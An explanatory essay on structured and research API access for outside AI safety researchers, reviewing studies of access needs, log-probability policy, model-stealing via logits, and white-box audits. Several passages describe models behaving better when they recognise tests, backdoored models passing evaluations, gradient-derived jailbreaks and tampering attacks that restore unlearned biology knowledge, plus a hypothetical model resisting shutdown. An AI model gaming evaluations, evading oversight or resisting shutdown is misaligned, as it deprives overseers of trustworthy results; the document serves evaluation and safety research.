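# Structured access for third-party research: what model access outside safety researchers need

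## What Bucknall and Trager studied and found

Structured access lets people use an AI model without having a copy of it. The model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a controlled channel that limits what they can do with it and stops them from copying or altering it to escape those limits. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022. Customers who build products on a model can usually work within such limits, but researchers studying its safety often can't, because they may have to retrain it or look inside it. Bucknall and Trager studied how much of this access researchers need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), where "frontier" models are the most capable of their day.

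Outside researchers' limited access had become a practical problem in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and Google released PaLM 2 in May, both only through chatbots and APIs. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs.) Neither company published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow whoever holds them to run and change it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could put questions to GPT-4 and read the answers, while OpenAI's own staff could also examine its internals, retrain it and compare it with its predecessors, knowing how each had been made.

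Benjamin Bucknall, then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reviewed the literature and conducted the interviews. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed and supervised the study. They asked how limited access to frontier models was affecting research, and which kinds of access researchers in different areas considered most important. They wanted the answers to help define "minimal sufficient access", the least access someone needs to carry out a given project, and so to guide the design of a "research API" for vetted outsiders.

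### Nineteen forms of access

Bucknall and Trager first listed the things a researcher can do with a model. The list covers language models built on the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most of its rivals. Readers need to know a few technical terms to understand it.

A language model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a prompt, it computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token:

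p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. Someone who sees the probabilities (or their logarithms, the log-probabilities) knows how likely each token was, while someone who sees only the text knows just which one was sampled.

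The model computes many intermediate values, called activations, before it produces the logits. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights change only during training. To train the model, the developer chooses a measure of error, called a loss function, and computes its gradients, which are numbers that measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. The training program then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, on chosen data or for a chosen goal.

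| Category | Forms of access | One research use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Basic sampling (sending prompts automatically and collecting the outputs); logits and probabilities; choice of sampling algorithm | Running thousands of test prompts to see how often a model misbehaves |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised, on example texts; with a loss function of the researcher's own; with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs | Finding abilities that a model shows only after fine-tuning |
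| Inspecting | Weights; activations and attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on the others); gradients; embeddings and the residual stream (the values passed between layers); the researcher's own calculations on any of these | Training a "probe", a small classifier that looks for a particular feature in the activations |
| Modifying | Weights; activations and attention patterns; embeddings and the residual stream; the researcher's own calculations that change values while the model runs | "Ablation": setting part of a model to zero, or to its average value, and watching what changes |
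| "Meta" | Training data; snapshots from different stages of training; model families (related models that differ in one respect, such as size); model information (architecture, size, training procedure) | Comparing a family's small and large members to see at what size an ability appears |

On 10 August 2023, the commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together offered five of these nineteen forms of access. All three companies allowed basic sampling and some control over the sampling algorithm. Only OpenAI showed probabilities, for at most the five most likely tokens. It was also the only company to offer supervised fine-tuning as standard, and only on its base GPT-3 models. OpenAI and Anthropic offered model families. None of the three offered any form of access in the inspecting or modifying categories.

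Access in one of the five categories does not necessarily include access in the others. A researcher can ablate part of a model without learning what values that part held, and can train a probe on activations without viewing them. A developer could in principle permit some experiments on a model's internals without revealing the underlying values.

### What 66 papers used

Between 3 and 7 April 2023, Bucknall collected the safety papers that five organisations had published since 2020. Three of them, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop frontier models; Redwood Research and Conjecture are smaller and known for safety research. He then added papers that cited these and screened the whole set by abstract, excluding surveys, opinion pieces, philosophy, work mainly on reinforcement-learning systems, and papers that did not make clear which models the researchers had used. This left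 66 papers, 30 from the five organisations and 36 from the citing literature.

He sorted them into four areas. Alignment research tries to make systems behave as users want, for instance more honestly. Evaluation measures what models can do and how safe they are. Interpretability tries to explain how models work internally, and robustness research tries to keep them reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. "Internal" access in the table below means the researchers or their organisation had built the model. Open-weight models, which Bucknall and Trager call open-source, have weights that anyone can download.

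| Papers | Total | Internal | Open-weight | API | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By company researchers | 37 | 26 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| By academics | 18 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| By both together | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| By independent researchers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| On evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| On interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| On robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
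| **All** | **66** | **32** | **22** | **6** | **6** |

Company researchers mostly studied their employers' models. Academics almost never could, and in 15 of their 18 papers they used only an API or only open-weight models. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on API access alone, while five of the six API-only papers were evaluations.

The lower half of the table partly reflects which kinds of access were available, so it shouldn't be read as a list of needs. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which the APIs of the time barely offered, and this partly explains the zero for alignment. But about five alignment papers involved no fine-tuning, and they too used internal or open-weight models. Those researchers may have needed something else that no API offered, or they may have used what was at hand, which is easiest for people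 who work at the company that made the model.

The totals also reflect the search's starting point, which was five organisations outside academia. It is therefore unsurprising that company researchers wrote more than half of the papers and that internal access is the most common type. The contrast between the company row and the academic row is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many papers each contains. Bucknall stopped collecting papers only a few weeks after GPT-4 came out, so the sample mostly describes how people worked before that release, which had made the question urgent.

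*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides a far larger count, though it covers all of science. It traced which language models researchers had used in 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that used more than one line of models (GPT, Llama, Qwen and so on), a rough stand-in for research on AI itself, 87.2% included an open-weight model and 64.6% a GPT model. Open-weight models are thus the norm in this group. Dunivin also gives a good reason not to infer what researchers need from what they use. Among papers that used a single line of models, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight one, after allowing for publication date and field. Their questions probably didn't differ that much from everyone else's, so price, language and local availability presumably influenced some of these choices.

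The worst gap in any such count is projects that were abandoned because researchers lacked access. These left no papers to find, so Bucknall and Trager had to ask people about them.

### Projects dropped and conclusions withheld

Bucknall interviewed twelve researchers online for about half an hour each, except for one fifteen-minute interview. Five held senior research posts, five were doctoral students and two were junior researchers without a doctorate. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Eight were affiliated primarily with universities, including two on sabbatical at companies, and the other four worked for companies. He asked everyone a standard set of questions about their own practice, access needs across the field and the future, and followed up freely. He transcribed the recordings, picked out the noteworthy passages and grouped them by theme.

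Seven of the eight academics said that access often determined whether a project went ahead. One recalled whole projects that their laboratory might have done with better access, but the group "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which requires fine-tuning access. Open-weight models did not solve the problem, because fine-tuning the largest of them was too expensive and complicated. A third had wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's API did not support. The same researcher said that an idea that had given mediocre results on one OpenAI model was revived when the company opened ChatGPT to API users.

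These are people's own accounts of work they did not do, given to an interviewer who was asking about access. They establish that access affects which projects get done and that this selection had already shaped the set of 66 papers, but they cannot show how many projects the field lost or whether those projects were any good.

Eight interviewees, including three from companies, complained about missing model information. Some did not know which model they were studying, and one had heard of OpenAI swapping models in the middle of an analysis. Another suspected that "fine-tuning" through OpenAI's API adjusted only a small part of the model. The researcher's team therefore used that method on a second model to make the two roughly comparable, but they could not check whether the guess was right.

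Without access to the training data, outside researchers cannot tell whether a model was taught a behaviour directly. Suppose a fine-tuned model resists being shut down. If the fine-tuning data contained text that encouraged this, the model learnt what it was shown. If not, the behaviour emerged from training on something else, which is more worrying.

One such misunderstanding appears in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which a researcher writing as janus described odd habits of text-davinci-002, a model on OpenAI's API. When asked whether bugs are real, the model gave nearly the same reply every time, and when asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. An earlier model, davinci, spread its answers much more widely. In both the text and its original title, janus attributed the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which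 people judge a model's outputs and further training rewards the model for the kind they prefer.

The premise was wrong because OpenAI had used human feedback without reinforcement learning. It had fine-tuned the model on texts written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalled talking about these quirks "due to RLHF" to dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

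Bucknall and Trager think the correction made the explanation irrelevant, which seems a little strong. The observations still held, and janus noted that models trained with RLHF appeared to show similar behavior. A commenter then pointed out that the top-rated outputs might themselves have come from RLHF-trained models, in which case text-davinci-002 could have acquired the behavior indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI would say only that the outputs came from a mix of earlier models. The original explanation may therefore have been partly right, but outsiders had no way to find out.

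More recent work suggests that the problem has continued beyond those models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes why it is hard to draw reliable conclusions about a model when outsiders can only send it text and read its replies. The developer may change the model. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. The product also adds hidden instructions, filters and tools to the model, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour. They often cannot see the model's probabilities either, and asking the model to state its confidence does not replace them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that lets users fix an exact version and also guarantees lasting access to it.

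### What each area needs

Bucknall and Trager used the papers and interviews to list the access needs of each research area. They include a form of access if it is essential for at least some projects that are currently valuable and practical, so much of the work in an area may not need it.

Evaluation required the least access of the kinds of research studied. Most of it consists of observing how a model behaves, and interviewees thought a lot of useful work could still be done with only basic sampling, provided that they could automate it and afford it. A doctoral student said that gathering enough outputs for statistically significant results could get expensive, despite OpenAI's programme of subsidised access for researchers. Evaluators also made heavy use of model families, and some wanted fine-tuning, since prompting alone can miss an ability that was acquired in the original training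 but appears only after fine-tuning. To explain why a model behaves as it does, evaluators would need model information and some view of the training data.

The finding that sampling is enough for much of this work is harder to apply to measurements meant to hold beyond the day of the test. Michaelov and colleagues agree that a closed model is enough for an existence proof, which shows that some model can do a certain thing. They accept closed models for lasting measurements only in principle, because the version would have to stay fixed. If an evaluator gets a model to produce dangerous instructions, later updates don't change the fact that it did. But if the evaluator reports that it does so in 2% of attempts, that rate describes a version that may no longer be available next month.

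Alignment researchers need to change models, so they need all three forms of fine-tuning, along with model families and model information. They also use some things the taxonomy doesn't cover. They pay people to label data, and they build chains in which one model writes prompts, a second answers them and a third grades the answers. Permission to access a model doesn't provide people to label data, and an interface made for one model at a time may not suit the chains.

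Interpretability research needs the most extensive and most sensitive access, because researchers have to inspect and modify both weights and activations. One interviewee explained that testing a hypothesis about how a model stores facts requires passing gradients through its layers, which comes close to exposing the weights. Another wanted only to run a procedure on the weights, without reading them, but thought that even this would reveal how many layers the model had. In 2023 most interpretability research used small models, some with a single layer, so limited access to closed frontier models was not yet holding much of it back. The interviewees disagreed about how far its methods would ever reach.

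Interpretability is also a field where access still visibly determines what kind of evidence researchers gather. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models, which a language model extracted from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Most of the findings rest on measurements and comparisons that didn't alter anything inside the model. When researchers intervened in a model or directly described what they saw in it, they mostly used open models.

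The study's evidence is weakest on robustness. Bucknall and Trager conclude that robustness research depends on fine-tuning and gradients, and that logits matter more to it than to other areas. Gradients are useful here because, when calculated with respect to the input, they show which small changes are most likely to make a model fail. But only seven papers support the conclusion, and at least three of them are about models that handle images, while the taxonomy describes language models. None of the twelve interviewees worked mainly on robustness, so no specialist could point out what the seven papers had left out.

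## The case for a controlled research interface

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane starts by noting that a trained model is both a file of numbers that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool for practical work such as writing essays or sorting social media posts. Publishing the file gives away both. A developer can instead keep the file and give others limited use of the tool.

Most earlier discussion of responsible publishing had been about what information to release and what to withhold. Shevlane doubts that this can work for a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone with enough information to use a model at all can also misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without a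 substitute for that code, but anyone who found one online had the whole chatbot. A developer also can't take information back or stop its recipients from sharing it.

Lending a model requires what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may use it and for what. A developer can build these controls into the model, for instance by leaving certain material out of its training, or into the procedure for getting access. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through a web page and an API. OpenAI relied heavily on procedural controls. It generally allowed safe uses such as extracting keywords, banned uses such as spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Every request passed through its servers, so it could watch for violations, cut off offenders and change the rules later.

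Controls on how a model is used achieve little if users can remove them, so the developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction. GPT-3's customers had no copy of the model to alter, but they could have used its outputs to train an imitation. A developer can make this harder by capping the number of queries. Shevlane didn't want to rule out all modification. OpenAI was then planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3 on the company's servers, and he suggested that developers vet such changes.

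### What Shevlane proposed for researchers

Safety researchers often want information about how a model works. Shevlane suggested two ways of giving them some of it. An outsider could upload a program that analyzes the model, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers an interface with deeper access to the model if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for a wider audience, he compared remote analysis to the privacy-preserving study of health data. He also proposed giving researchers snapshots of the model from earlier stages of training.

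Shevlane left open how deep such access could go before it revealed too much, such as whether researchers could study single neurons or only the broad activity of whole layers. Bucknall and Trager, whom Shevlane advised on their study, instead asked how much depth researchers need. Much of evaluation needs little, so a developer can provide that access without settling Shevlane's question, but the question remains for interpretability researchers, who need a great deal.

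### The research API

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a research API, either on the same infrastructure as the commercial API or as a separate service with tighter security. In their executive summary, they refer to four features beyond ordinary sampling but list five.

Researchers would learn which model they are using, how large it is, how the developer fine-tuned it and what its training data contained. Because rivals could exploit this information, only the most trusted researchers would receive it, and they would have to keep it confidential. Confidentiality weakens the remedy. A confidential briefing would have kept janus from forming the mistaken theory about text-davinci-002, but janus could not have published the reason the theory was wrong, so readers could not have checked it.

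Researchers would also see logits and choose how the model turns them into text. Some behaviour appears only under certain sampling settings, so an evaluator limited to the defaults may miss it. Stable versions, which stay available after newer models come out, would let others repeat an experiment. Everyone on the service could do supervised fine-tuning, and trusted researchers who showed a need could do more. The developer would also explain what its fine-tuning procedure does. Bucknall and Trager think this explanation would reveal little about the underlying model. Model families would let researchers trace a difference in behaviour to a single cause.

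Bucknall and Trager left out access to internals, including weights and activations, because these are sensitive and, in their judgement, the methods that used them were immature in 2023. Activations are sensitive partly because someone with comprehensive access to them can work out the weights approximately. They expected internals to matter more if interpretability matured.

The omission affects robustness research as well as interpretability, because robustness researchers need gradients, which are also internals. The research API would therefore serve them only in part. The API also leaves out Shevlane's upload-and-run arrangement, which might have covered some of the gap. One interviewee in the study thought that causal tracing, which maps where in a model a computation happens, could work without showing anyone the actual numbers.

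### What log-probabilities add

Suppose that the right answer to a question is a single token and that the model gives it 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees only text has to ask repeatedly and count. The standard error of the resulting estimate, for probability p and n samples, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.022

If an evaluator estimates a token's probability from 100 samples, the result is 5%, give or take about 2.2 percentage points. Reducing that margin to half a point takes 1,900 samples. If the API returns log-probabilities, the evaluator needs only one request, which returns −3.0 for that token, or a probability of about 5% (e^−3.0).

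Log-probabilities have a greater advantage over sampling when the behaviour is rare. If a model gives a dangerous one-token answer once in 10,000 tries, 100 samples will miss it 99% of the time. Researchers could detect it from the token's log-probability, but an API that lists only the few most likely tokens probably won't include that token.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, likewise recommend log-probabilities because they make results less noisy and so reduce the cost of testing. The gain is smaller for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the probability of the final token depends on that reasoning and the evaluator still has to sample many chains of it. Averaging the final-token probabilities across those samples still gives a steadier estimate than counting right answers.

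### From 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, OpenAI offered outsiders more access than Anthropic or Google did, so its later choices are especially informative. The right-hand column below is based mainly on OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its running list of API changes.

| Feature | OpenAI, August 2023 | OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | No architecture, size or training procedure | Announcements of GPT-6 models give prices and intended uses |
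| Probabilities | The five likeliest tokens | None on GPT-6 Astra |
| Sampling control | Temperature and several other settings | No custom temperature or top_p (a cut-off for unlikely tokens) on GPT-6 Astra |
| Stable versions | No entry in the study's catalogue | Dated versions of some models; shutdown dates for others |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised, on base GPT-3 models | No announcement between June and early November |
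| Model families | Four sizes of GPT-3 | Several GPT-6 models that OpenAI distinguishes by price and use |

OpenAI and Google first widened and then narrowed access to token probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports successfully requesting the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. Another user, in a post about empty log-probabilities, reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only when reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model, has no setting to switch reasoning off and returns no log-probabilities. Google added probabilities after 2023, but when J_Kvt asked on its developer forum about *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended.

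Dated versions make it easier for researchers to repeat an experiment, but providers eventually shut them down. OpenAI set shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images and advised customers to rerun their evaluations.

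The model families are also less useful to researchers than they look. Bucknall and Trager didn't count Google's three models of 2023 as a family, because Google had optimised them for different purposes. OpenAI's announcements describe GPT-6.1 Terra as suited to visual reasoning, computer use and clear writing, and GPT-6.1 Sol as suited to complex coding at a lower cost than Astra. If two such models behave differently, a researcher can't tell whether the cause is size, training data or fine-tuning.

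OpenAI has also added automatic monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment while GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, and that can stop a conversation for review. This use control could interrupt experiments in which researchers provoke misbehaviour to study it.

### What an interface gives away

Neither the changelog nor the reply on Google's forum explains why the log-probabilities went. One possible reason is that they reveal something about the model's design. In its last step, a language model turns a list of d internal numbers into one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The number d is the model's width. It is typically in the thousands, while the vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens or more. The step is a multiplication by a fixed table of weights, W:

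z = W h

Here h is the list of d numbers and z is the much longer list of logits. Every logit is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, so the lists of logits can vary in at most d independent directions, regardless of the prompts. If the width d were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. An observer with enough complete lists can work out the width by finding the number of directions. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

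Companies guard such facts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's size, and Bucknall and Trager note that knowing a model's size can encourage rivals to build something as large. But knowing a model's width isn't enough to run it. Bucknall and colleagues think that contracts between developers and evaluators could deal with the risk, perhaps with software that detects the pattern of queries used to extract such facts. That seems proportionate for a small number of named researchers, and it would hinder their research far less than losing log-probabilities altogether.

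Ordinary text outputs can reveal more about a model than its width. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Such copying needs only the access that paying customers already have, so denying researchers a better interface would do little to prevent it.

### Whom to trust, and with what

Bucknall and Trager's main proposal for reducing the risk of leaks is to vary access with trust. Many researchers would get shallow access, while a few, under confidentiality agreements and with good security, would get the more sensitive kinds. Nobody would get more access than their project needed. A board independent of the company's own research would review each application. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and who belongs in which tier.

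Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, want developers to publish their rules for access in advance. Each company would assess every kind of access for every group of users and state when it would grant or withdraw it. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define "trusted". Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes run the access tiers instead. That would help most where a company has a reason to refuse access, such as expecting an embarrassing result, because a board appointed by the company might not help in those cases.

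OpenAI already gives approved users different levels of access to its models' riskier abilities. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security specialists general models for defensive work and, after a separate approval, models trained for tasks such as penetration testing. Approved life-science organisations can use GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research. OpenAI can therefore vet outsiders and run separate services for them, but its changelog for June to early November 2026 lists no similar programme that gives safety researchers deeper access to the models they study.

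Technical tools could reduce how much developers and outside researchers have to trust each other. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a privacy technology group, in which researchers write their analysis code against mock data and a mock system. The developer then runs the code on the real data and system, much as Shevlane had suggested.

Such arrangements mainly protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Michael Osborne, an Oxford engineering researcher, argue that evaluators have secrets too. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists if

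P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator mainly wants to hide its test questions and scoring methods. If the developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and the next score will mean little. The problem resembles the Volkswagen case, in which cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and behaved differently outside it. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the model throughout. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from it.

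By this standard, upload-and-run has a serious weakness. One 2023 design by Andrew Trask and colleagues requires the model's owner to read and approve all the evaluator's code. A later demonstration came closer to shielding both sides by using a secure enclave, a protected area on a chip. But it handled only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Secrecy also has a drawback for evaluators. After the group now called METR audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach.

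A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, without any new technology. Shevlane had already imagined a central host for many developers' models, where experts would decide who could use what. Developers would have to give up some control. Bucknall and Trager also warn that such a body could break competition law or strengthen the leading companies.

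Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consider the developer's security in more detail. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts. They rated how far each kind of access would help an attacker:

| Access | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Getting round its safeguards |
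|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, including logits | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also don't match the research API well. Bucknall and Trager include fine-tuning and leave out reading internals, but Hurel and colleagues consider the category that contains fine-tuning the riskiest overall, ahead of reading internals. However, that category covers tampering with a model that other people use. A researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers endangers far fewer people, as long as the copy stays there.

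An incident in the RUSI report supports Shevlane's preference for giving researchers access through an interface instead of a copy of the model. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had used an interface, they would have had no weights to leak.

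Hurel and colleagues recommend access that expires automatically, secure environments from which nobody can export data, logs of evaluators' sessions, and reviews of their query patterns. Logs and reviews could catch someone copying the model, but they would also show the developer the test questions that Bucknall and colleagues want to protect. An intermediary could keep the logs and alert the developer only to suspicious activity.

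## The case for letting external evaluators see inside the model

Bucknall and Trager designed their research API for many kinds of researchers and left a model's internals out of it. Bucknall soon co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a smaller group, the external evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, needs much more access, including to the model's internals.

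With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as log-probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change everything in the model, including its weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have model information, such as documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, evaluators of the leading closed models had worked with black-box access and a little model information.

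### What prompting can miss

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just twenty tokens, so evaluators can only ever try a tiny share of them. Statistics help up to a point. If an evaluator draws n prompts at random and the model passes every time, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

With 3,000 prompts, that limit is 0.1%. But it applies only to the kind of prompts the evaluator sampled, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A model with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt could easily pass all 3,000.

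Black-box results can also mislead, even if the developer has never seen the test questions. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from a separate filter, and the model itself may still answer if someone bypasses that filter. Asking the model to explain its output doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match the process that produced the output.

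Gradients speed up the search for failures. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing gradients on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. Evaluators with access to a closed model's own gradients could search for attacks on it directly.

Access to internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot panders to its user's views. Failing to find examples by prompting the model proves little. With access to activations, an evaluator can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than a large set of unbiased answers, though a different classifier might have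 succeeded.

Information about a model mostly helps evaluators decide what to investigate. If they know what the developer has already tested, they can test something else. Sometimes examining the information directly reveals a problem, as when researchers searched widely used training datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

### Running any analysis without holding the weights

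Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. Evaluators could run any procedure on the model, including computing gradients, changing activations and fine-tuning, but they could not copy its weights. They say this would allow every evaluation technique that full white-box access does.

The proposal is close to Shevlane's idea of uploading an analysis for the developer to run. Its disagreement with Bucknall and Trager is smaller than it looks, and is mainly over whether the interface should also run calculations on the model's internals.

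Such calculations again raise the risk of leaks, which a simple ban on sharing weights wouldn't remove. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but someone may be able to reconstruct all of them from the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure.

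Evaluators who need full access could work in secure rooms at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Contracts and professional rules could cover confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues think that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to rivals, because rivals try to hire them. That seems right for an evaluator who works with one company, but less so for one who works with several and could carry what they learn between them.

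### The merits of black-box tests

While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. The view has more disinterested defenders. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and also has several merits.

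Black-box tests examine the system that people will use. Training data and training methods are weaker evidence, because the same data or method can produce models that behave quite differently. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and evaluators can run them before release, including on situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test works on models with different designs, whereas white-box tests often have to be adapted to each model. Regulators can therefore standardise black-box tests, which also take few resources to repeat.

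A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice.

However, they don't claim that black-box access is always enough. To decide how much more an evaluator needs, they suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The evaluator states a default assumption and decides how often it is acceptable to be wrong, and these choices determine what evidence is required. They compare the default assumption to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

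A black-box test that finds nothing gives no reason to drop a presumption that a model is safe, but it doesn't settle much if a very capable model is presumed dangerous until someone shows otherwise. In that case, the developer has a reason to offer deeper access. Cen and Alur mostly discuss systems such as hiring tools, where a regulator wants to measure a rate of discrimination. Black-box tests are good at measuring such rates but much worse at showing that a model has no knowledge of how to make a biological weapon.

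### An experiment on hidden knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators find more when they can alter a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They kept eight versions from each method and added one published by another group, for a total of 65 models.

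They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's activations or weights. They measured success by the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the best version from three of the eight methods and the average for all eight.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
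|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Average of all eight methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |

Representation rerouting scored best overall at removing hazardous knowledge while keeping the model useful. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but altering the model brought almost all of it back. Tamper attack resistance held up best against such changes, but it hurt the model's fluency.

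Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Even the fine-tuning on biology papers seems to have uncovered what the models already knew rather than taught them the answers, because the best attack of this type raised the original model's score by only one percentage point.

Fine-tuning can help evaluators assess a closed model even though its users can't alter the weights. Che and colleagues found that models that gave way under several of the tampering attacks also tended to give way to prompts, and that fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack did. Fine-tuning can therefore give evaluators a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. The estimate is very cautious, because tampering brought the score to 61% on average, against 32% for prompts. A developer could reasonably object if a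 regulator treated the higher number as the risk from ordinary users, though it would be the more relevant number if someone stole the weights.

The experiment tested only one small model and one kind of hidden knowledge. Its results also support fine-tuning access more directly than access to activations. Evaluators could therefore have found much of what the prompts missed by using the research API, if the developer had let them train on sensitive material.

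### Interpretability, then and now

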